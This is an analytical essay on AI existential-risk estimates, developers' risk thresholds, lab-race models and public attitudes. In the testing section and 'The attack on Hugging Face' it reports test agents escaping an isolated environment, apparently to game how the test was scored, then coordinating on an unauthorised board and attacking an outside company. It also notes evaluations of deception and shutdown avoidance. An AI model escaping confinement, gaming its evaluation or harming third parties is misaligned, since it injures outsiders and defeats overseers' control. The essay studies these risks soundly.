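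Company heads have been less precise. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could mean many things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but declined to give a number. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%, and that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. If Musk was comparing expected values, at a 20% chance of extinction he considers the loss less than four times as large as the gain.

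### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The outcomes differ enormously in size. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, so the MIT experts' 10% and Hubinger's 10% are barely comparable. Even collapse falls far short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that could wreck the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. Definitions of existential risk vary too. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but excludes one in which AI systems rule politically and leave people free in their private lives. Someone who considers the second future a catastrophe should report a higher number, even if they expect the same things to happen.

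The timing of the danger matters as much. If the danger stayed constant, a 10% risk per decade would mean a risk of about 54% by 2100. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to fall in the next few years, in which case his figure for the century would be much closer to 10%.

Estimates of the danger also depend on other assumptions, such as how fast AI research will progress. Two forecasters might both accept the expert panel's medians of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and ignore the cases in between. If one thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. The estimates differ only because the forecasters disagree about the speed of progress.

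A bigger problem is that estimates can contain hidden assumptions about what governments will do. One of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their low estimates depend on regulation and can't be used to argue against it. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Williams's 70% estimate leaves out such laws, so he and an optimist on the panel could share the same view of the technology and differ only over how politicians will respond.

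The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked another group only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, compared with 5% for AI disasters of every kind, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. A difference of five points between two surveys may therefore come almost entirely from phrasing.

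These problems carry over into models that use these estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state racing to build superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. It bases this on a median of around 5% for extinction, on the finding that 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters, and on an older survey's 31% for "bad or extremely bad outcomes". The second figure is a share of researchers, while the other two are probabilities of different events. The choice of figure matters because, under the simple formula for thresholds, a 15% risk is worth taking only if the loss is less than 5.7 times the gain. At 5%, the loss could be up to 19 times the gain.

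### Why evidence has not brought the estimates together

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants, who were all specialists in the subject, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. After weeks of reading and arguing, neither side had moved much towards the other.

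The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups, which was roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such things could happen.

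Estimates differ this widely partly because disagreements about individual steps multiply. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat, humanity bans it first, the AI's goals are harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. Suppose one person gives each a 20% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. For someone who gives each an 80% chance, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Neither person holds an extreme view about any single step, but the second estimate is 256 times smaller than the first.

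Survival would also be weak evidence of who was right. If humanity is alive and well in 2100, a person who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and a person who put it at 25% will have given it 75%, so the result favours the first person by a factor of only about 1.3. The opposite result would favour the second person by a factor of 25, but it would come too late to guide decisions about the risk.

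Even if estimates agreed, they could still be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Developers train these models on much of the same human writing, including the surveys, so the 241 answers together may be little more evidence than a single answer.

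### The same threshold and opposite choices

Take two governments with the payoffs used earlier, +100 for success and −900 for catastrophe, and so the same threshold of 10%. The first agrees with the least worried quarter of researchers and puts the risk of going ahead at 1%. For it, the step is worth 99 − 9 = 90. The second agrees with the most worried quarter and puts the risk at 25%, so the step is worth 75 − 225 = −150. The first government builds and the second refuses. A third, which accepts the median of 10%, has no preference either way. (The survey asked about all future AI, so using its figures for a single step is only an illustration.)

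A safety test could change either government's decision, but only if the result is strong enough evidence. If the system fails, the first government should stop only if a failure is at least 11 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, the smallest ratio that would raise its estimate of the danger from 1% to 10%. If the system passes, the second government should go ahead only if a pass is at least three times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. A weaker test would change neither decision, and each government could honestly say it had taken the result into account.

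Asking each side what finding would change its decision can help show whether a dispute is about beliefs or values. If both can name one, they disagree at least partly about the facts and can look for evidence together. If no finding would change one side's decision, or if it would demand a risk below one in a million, the obstacle is its threshold or its fallback. Each side can also be asked what it would do if it believed the other's estimate. The two governments above would each make the other's decision, while a government with a threshold of 0.1% would refuse at either estimate. It helps to record the answers before the evidence arrives, because people may be tempted to decide afterwards that a worrying result was never the important one.

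Some well-known disputes about AI would continue even if the parties agreed on how dangerous it is. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if developers cannot align its goals with human welfare. The investor Marc Andreessen wants faster growth and little regulation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities. A proof that superintelligence was safe would remove MIRI's main objection, but it would probably do little to satisfy DAIR, which objects to who holds power and who gets hurt now.

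The AI Impacts survey also suggests that researchers' estimates of the danger do not determine how fast they want AI to develop. In the 2024 round, half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, yet when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Some who chose a faster pace may be willing to accept a high risk, while others may doubt that a slowdown would make anyone safer. The figures do not distinguish the two groups, but a follow-up question about what would change their minds could.

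### Whether builders are the people who see little danger

If people decide whether to build AI partly by how dangerous they think it is, those who build it will tend to be those who think it is safe. Imagine five equally well-informed teams that put the risk at 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 40%, an average of 14.4%. If all five have a threshold of 10%, only the first three build, and the average among the builders is 4%. No team has reasoned badly, but anyone who asked only the builders would hear a figure less than a third as high. (When a single team is enough to cause the harm, this becomes the unilateralist's curse.)

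There is some evidence of such sorting. Coxon left, and so did Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who concluded that AI development needs real government oversight. But the estimates from inside the companies fit a simple version of the argument poorly. Hubinger and Nanda give estimates of at least 10% and have stayed. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk.

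One explanation is that companies attract people who expect AI to become very powerful, and anyone who expects that has more reason both to build it and to fear it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which those at universities were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than those at the leading companies. Another is that employees can think AI as a whole is very dangerous and still think their own employer makes it less dangerous. Companies would then be attracting people who believe this about them, and none of these surveys measures that belief.

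The samples are too poor for us to tell how strong any of this is. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed the company employees, found them through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented among them. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey under-represents employees of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

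Cautious people are also a selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers, though the wording differed a little and they were asked more than two years later. Surveys of researchers may have a milder form of this selection bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about age or field, but nobody can directly check the opinions of people who did not answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting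 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

### Whether an interest in building lowers the estimate

Selection can occur even if everyone reasons impartially, but people who stand to gain from AI may also talk themselves into believing that it is safe. The best evidence of this kind of bias comes from outside AI. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. The two sides' guesses were about $19,000 apart when participants learned their roles before reading the file, and about $7,000 apart when they learned them afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start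 also failed to settle more often, in 28% of cases compared with 6%.

An AI company is in the first position, since it already wants to build when it reads each new piece of evidence about danger. However, nobody has run a comparable experiment on estimates of AI catastrophe, and we can't infer the size of the effect here from its size in a lawsuit. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind does accept the principle, and in her interview she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

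People's interests may also change what they say without changing what they believe. Coxon claims that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, a low public estimate of the danger is weak evidence of a low private one.

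Pressure can also raise estimates of the danger. Safety organisations raise money and attract staff because people think the danger is great, and researchers who have spent ten years warning about AI would find it painful to conclude that they were wrong. Even a company may gain from frightening talk, since it makes the product sound powerful. Coxon evidently expected people to suspect this, because he insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt".

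People's motives cannot show whose estimate of the danger is right, but they are a good reason to ask for the reasoning behind each estimate and to have someone without a stake check it. This applies to people worried about AI as much as to people building it.

### What better testing could settle

Testing can settle many questions about existing AI systems. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps people make a virus, whether it deceives its users, whether it tries to escape from a test, and how often a monitor catches it. Real incidents can also answer such questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, investigators concluded that the agents did this mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it. The incident refutes the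 claim that AI agents escape confinement only in fiction, so anyone whose low estimate of the danger depended on that claim should raise it.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways to survive, and testing bears most on two of them, harmless goals and reliable detection. But a system may behave well only while it is weak or knows that someone is watching, and researchers must still extrapolate to systems that nobody has built. A trend across several generations of models would make that extrapolation more reliable, though it could not rule out a sudden change.

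Testing is less useful for judging whether AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity, since a model's present abilities put only a loose limit on what its successors can do. An optimist may expect governments to step in with a ban after a serious accident, but experiments on current models can hardly test that prediction, which depends on voters, rivalries between states and the speed of legislation years from now.

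## Why developers may accept more risk than the people exposed to it

A developer that counts only part of the loss from a catastrophe will usually accept more risk than the people exposed to it, even if they all agree on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Counting part of the loss

If an actor counts only a share k of the loss L, its threshold rises from B / (B + L) to

B / (B + kL)

Suppose the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 99. An actor that counts the whole loss (k = 1) has a threshold of 1/100, or 1%. If it counts a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 1/10.9, or about 9%, and if it counts a hundredth, about 50%. Economists call the part of the loss it leaves out an externality, and the textbook example is smoke from a factory.

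Developers rarely receive the whole gain either, since users and imitators get some of it. If a developer receives a share g of the gain, its threshold becomes gB / (gB + kL). A company that gets a tenth of the gain and counts a tenth of the loss has the same 1% threshold as society. One that gets a hundredth of the gain and counts a tenth of the loss has a threshold of 0.1%, which is too cautious. AI companies therefore accept too much risk only if they ignore a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, so showing that they ignore much of the harm isn't enough.

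Developers are likely to accept more risk of a large disaster than the people exposed to it would. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does, but its profits have no similar limit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's test agents harmed an outside company when they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

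OpenAI stood to gain from the test by learning what its own product could do. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and had no say in how well OpenAI isolated the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). During those four days, OpenAI could not have taken the harm into account, however conscientious it was, because it did not know it had caused any.

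OpenAI later paused part of its training, so it bore some of the loss and its k was above zero. The test was also a precaution, since releasing a system without finding out whether it can break into computers could put far more people at risk. But a precaution that protects future users can still endanger others, and when this one failed, it harmed someone other than the company that chose it. The damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe, so the incident is evidence of how such harm can arise, but not much evidence of how large it could be.

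### When the developers would die too

Extinction is different because the developers would die along with everyone else. They may still accept a higher risk of it than others would, because they can leave everyone else's deaths out of their decision and may have more to gain.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) calls one such case "disproportionate winners". A firm and the rest of society suffer equally if a technology proves harmful, but the firm gains more if it proves beneficial. With the numbers above, a firm that suffers the full 99 but gains 10 where others gain 1 has a threshold of 10/109, or about 9%, the same as a firm that gains 1 but ignores nine-tenths of the loss.

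A later paper by Charles Jones provides a way to put this in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies about $10 million for a whole life. Someone who expects AI to bring them $100,000 would then accept a risk of about 1%. An executive who expects $1 million would accept about 9%, although both would lose their lives. (This is only a sketch. People do not value a large risk of death in proportion to a small one, and richer people usually pay more to stay alive.)

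However, concern for a small circle of other people removes nearly all of the difference between the executive's threshold and the public's. Suppose the executive cares about 100 ordinary people as much as about themselves, and counts those people's gains as well as their deaths. The total gain is then $11 million and the total loss is $1.01 billion, so the threshold falls to about 1.1%. An individual developer would remain much bolder than the public for this reason only if they were very selfish or worked for a company that left them no room to act on their concern.

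Jones finds that in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. No company that counted only the benefit to its own staff would find that much worth spending, because its calculation would omit the benefit to everyone else alive today.

Developers may also be unusually willing to take risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that the decision to deploy transformative AI will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers and public appearances indicate "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". The decision would then reflect a much higher tolerance for risk than the median person has. But this is an impression of some famous people, and nobody has measured their attitudes. A founder who risked a fortune on a start-up may be less willing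 to risk everyone's lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* itself cites a theory that evolution made people more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to equal risks that strike individuals separately, as most business failures do.

The people who define the danger may also have unusual values. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the leading approach to studying existential risk for relying on moral views that few people share. Under a common definition in that approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, even if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. Anyone who accepts this definition and thinks that holding back now would mean holding back forever should accept almost any risk, because they would consider the alternative just as catastrophic. But someone with the same values who expects only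 a delay should be extremely cautious, as Bostrom was in 2003. Unrepresentative values can therefore make people accept either more risk or less. Cremer and Kemp mainly object to a small group's values affecting judgements about a risk to everybody.

### Three labs in a race

Competition can lead firms to take risks that are bad even for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

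Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out how much of AI labs' haste comes from competition and how much from ignoring harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among research to make its models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. If one lab causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, all three lose everything.

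Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In the main example, a year of research cuts the hazard by about 64%. A lab that moves slowly will know more by the time it reaches the most dangerous models, but it also spends longer exposed to each earlier model.

A lab's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (E + qW)

Here T is the number of months the lab takes, and r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. E is the value each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. W is an extra prize, three times as large as E, for the commercial leader, and q is the lab's chance of winning it. A one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises q from 33% to 55%.

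Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so one more month of delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning the prize. Each loses only 0.25% of the prize's value to discounting. The labs should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A lab that waits alone also falls behind its rivals and loses another 2.5% of its payoff, or 2.75% in all. It counts only a third of the benefit of reducing the danger, because the other two-thirds goes to its two rivals. Waiting a month is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if it reduces the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percentage points, or about 8.3 points. That is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

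| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but each counts only a third of that hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
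| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Using only 0.06% of computing power for research would not stop it completely, because Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months and so grows almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months.

Gan splits the 8.3 points into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the uncounted share of the hazard and 7.5 for the contest. But the 7.5 also depends on the uncounted hazard, which triples the 2.5% that a lab loses in the contest by delaying a month. The two effects multiply each other, so their importance depends on which one is removed first. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the uncounted share is removed first, for an average of 65%.

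Restraint by one lab achieves little because most of the risk comes from the other two. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, because they gain less from speed with one fewer serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three labs. Even if the rivals did not respond, the risk would be about 61%.

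Spending more on safety without limiting speed helps more, but labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4.1%. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but leaves speed to each company, so Gan expects it to lower the risk without slowing the race.

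Open publication does slow the labs, at least in the ideal case where each one publishes every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves all three forward together, so the lab weighs the danger and the time saved in the same proportion as it would under a common rule. The labs slow to the same 0.06%. Gan notes that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. But his analysis treats the danger as one of AI systems escaping control. If the greater danger is that somebody uses AI to make a virus, publishing everything could speed up the catastrophe.

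### What Gan's numbers depend on

The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't be evidence that they do.

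If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, which is the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for AI takeover by 2100, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the uncounted hazard does. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the uncounted hazard push labs past the 50% share without any contest. AI researchers' median estimates, at 5% to 10%, fall in this range. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how much higher.

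The value of delay depends even more on safety research. If that research produced no knowledge, going slowly would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who doubts that safety research can make much progress before the dangerous systems exist has good reason to reject the 69 months of delay.

The calculation leaves out the public. Gan's common rule is whatever is best for the three labs together, so the harm each lab ignores is harm to its two competitors. In a catastrophe, a lab loses the prize and the value it hoped to keep, but it would have neither if it never finished, so it would always prefer a gamble to giving up and slows down only because waiting improves its odds. Ordinary people, however, have lives to lose whether or not anyone builds the technology. Counting those lives would favour even more caution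 than the common rule does, although counting what customers gain from better AI could favour less caution.

### How fast firms adopt a risky technology

Many harms from AI would not put the firm that caused them out of business. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) compare how soon firms would adopt a new technology with how soon they should. The disasters they consider include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks.

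In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop. The yearly damage in each industry is between one and five times its output. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so society should start with the industries where the technology could do the least harm and extend it to others as confidence grows.

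Adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. There are two reasons for society to wait longer for a better technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when things go wrong, and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

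Firms look only at the damage they would suffer themselves. For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set this at the square root of the damage to society, with both measured as multiples of output. If the damage to society would be four times an industry's output, a firm there counts damage of only twice its output. With the slower rate of improvement, their formula says that industry should adopt in about year 40, but the firm adopts in about year 29. The last industries adopt roughly 12 years too soon at this rate, and 19 years at the faster rate.

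Industries can also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so an industry where the technology could do great public harm may be among the first to use it. A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct both the speed and the order of adoption. In the example, the tax on the industry just described would start at about 71% of output and fall to about 20% by year 29 if no disaster had occurred. A single tax rate for all industries can slow adoption but can't change the order, which would require a different measure, such as temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries.

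All of this assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that some problems are found only by using a technology on a larger scale, which makes waiting worth less. They propose capping how fast a technology may expand in a given period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Gradual adoption still makes sense under either kind of learning, but the 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts or recommendations.

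### What people say they would accept

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports doing so. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

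Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work with the institute, cite its poll finding that 64% of Americans would want superintelligence held back until it is shown to be safe and controllable. They also report a 2023 YouGov poll on concern about extinction. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives newer figures from Pew and Yahoo News/YouGov, which the teacher says an AI agent found. The polling firm Public First asked people in Britain about extinction before the country's 2023 AI safety summit.

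| Question | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction? | US, 2023 | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | UK, before the 2023 summit | 48% agreed, 12% disagreed |
| How likely is AI to "destroy humanity" someday? | US, October 2025 | 53% at least somewhat likely |
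| Should developers hold back superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | US, 2025 | 64% yes |
| Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | US, February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |

Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In the Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), about half of adults in the United States said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Attitudes in a company's home country may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone exposed to its systems would accept.

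These questions don't measure the highest risk a person would tolerate. "Demonstrably safe" could mean no risk to one respondent and a 1% risk to another. The answers also depend on both risk tolerance and beliefs about the danger, so a person may oppose superintelligence because they think it is very dangerous rather than because they tolerate little risk.

The more detailed questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer to measuring risk tolerance. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction from AI within a decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and then chose between speeding AI up, keeping the current pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. The estimate at which people start choosing to slow down could serve as a very rough measure of tolerance, because people also want AI to slow down or speed up for reasons unrelated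 to extinction.

As in the surveys of researchers, a poll's design can affect the answers. YouGov lists several differences between two American polls on AI and human extinction. One asked about a pause in AI research after raising the possibility of extinction, and the other asked before. One of the polls also listed eight other possible causes of extinction and did not ask people who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were.

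Polls like these also don't show how much people care. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait, yet never think about it when voting. This is a reason to doubt that public opinion will restrain developers, but it doesn't mean that people consent to the risk.

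### Chosen and imposed risk

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits, both for activities people choose, such as skiing, and for risks they have little choice about, such as those from electric power. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk when they choose it. If that held for AI, a person who would accept a 1% risk as a developer would accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk as a bystander, even with the same gains and losses. Developers would then accept more risk than the public even if they were completely unselfish.

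Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or be able to change them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high. A small group from one organisation can't represent the public, but the study shows that researchers can ask people what risk they would accept separately from how large they think the present risk is.

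Choice also probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Skiers choose to ski, but they also control their speed, understand the danger and can kill only a few people at a time. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reviewed later studies and found that control, familiarity, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect which risks people accept. Starr's factor of a thousand may combine several of these, so applying it to AI as if it were a constant would be unjustified.

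AI developers differ from the public in most of these respects, since they choose the risk, know the technology and have some control over it. The two groups are therefore likely to tolerate different levels of risk whichever respect matters most, but the remedy depends on which one it is. If people mainly object to having had no choice, a vote might lead them to accept a risk they would otherwise reject. If they care more about control, they may want proof that somebody can shut the system down. If they object to how large the disaster could be, neither a vote nor that proof would reassure them much.

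## How fear of a rival's victory raises the risk accepted

In the earlier example, the prospect of a hated rival's victory raised a government's risk threshold from 10% to 50%. The size of the effect depends on enmity. Let an actor value its own success at 1, catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If the alternative to going ahead is a safe victory for the rival, the actor should go ahead when

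1 − p > 1 − e, or p < e

An actor's risk threshold equals its enmity if its rival would run no risk of catastrophe. If the rival would run a 20% risk, an actor with an enmity of 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 60%.

An actor can strongly dislike a rival and still have low enmity. The government in the example values success at +100, the rival's victory at −400 and catastrophe at −900, so its enmity is 500/1,000, or 0.5. A government that hates the rival just as much but takes the impersonal view, and so values catastrophe at −99,900, has an enmity of only 0.005. Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery implies an enmity close to zero. A selfish ruler who expects to be executed if a rival wins has an enmity near 1 even if he hates no one, because he would also die in a catastrophe.

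These thresholds treat the rival's conduct as fixed, but in a race the rival also decides how much risk to accept, and each side's choice affects the other's.

### A race between equally hostile teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it.

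For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2 and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They begin with the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

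Suppose every team chooses the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains the team εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

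If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety. Teams always take full precautions at zero enmity, so the contest causes all the danger here. In Gan's model of three labs, harm that the labs don't count also contributes to the danger.

### What teams know about one another

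If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is c/2. Strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer, while weak teams compensate by taking risks. This bunches the scores together, so giving up a little safety gains a team more places in the race than it would if no team knew its own capability. In the two-team example, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67%.

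If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but the second-strongest limits how careful it can be. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. The second team could overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be no safer than

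s = Δ / e

With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If enmity is 1, its safety is only 0.2.

The percentages below are average chances of disaster when μ = 1, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
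| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

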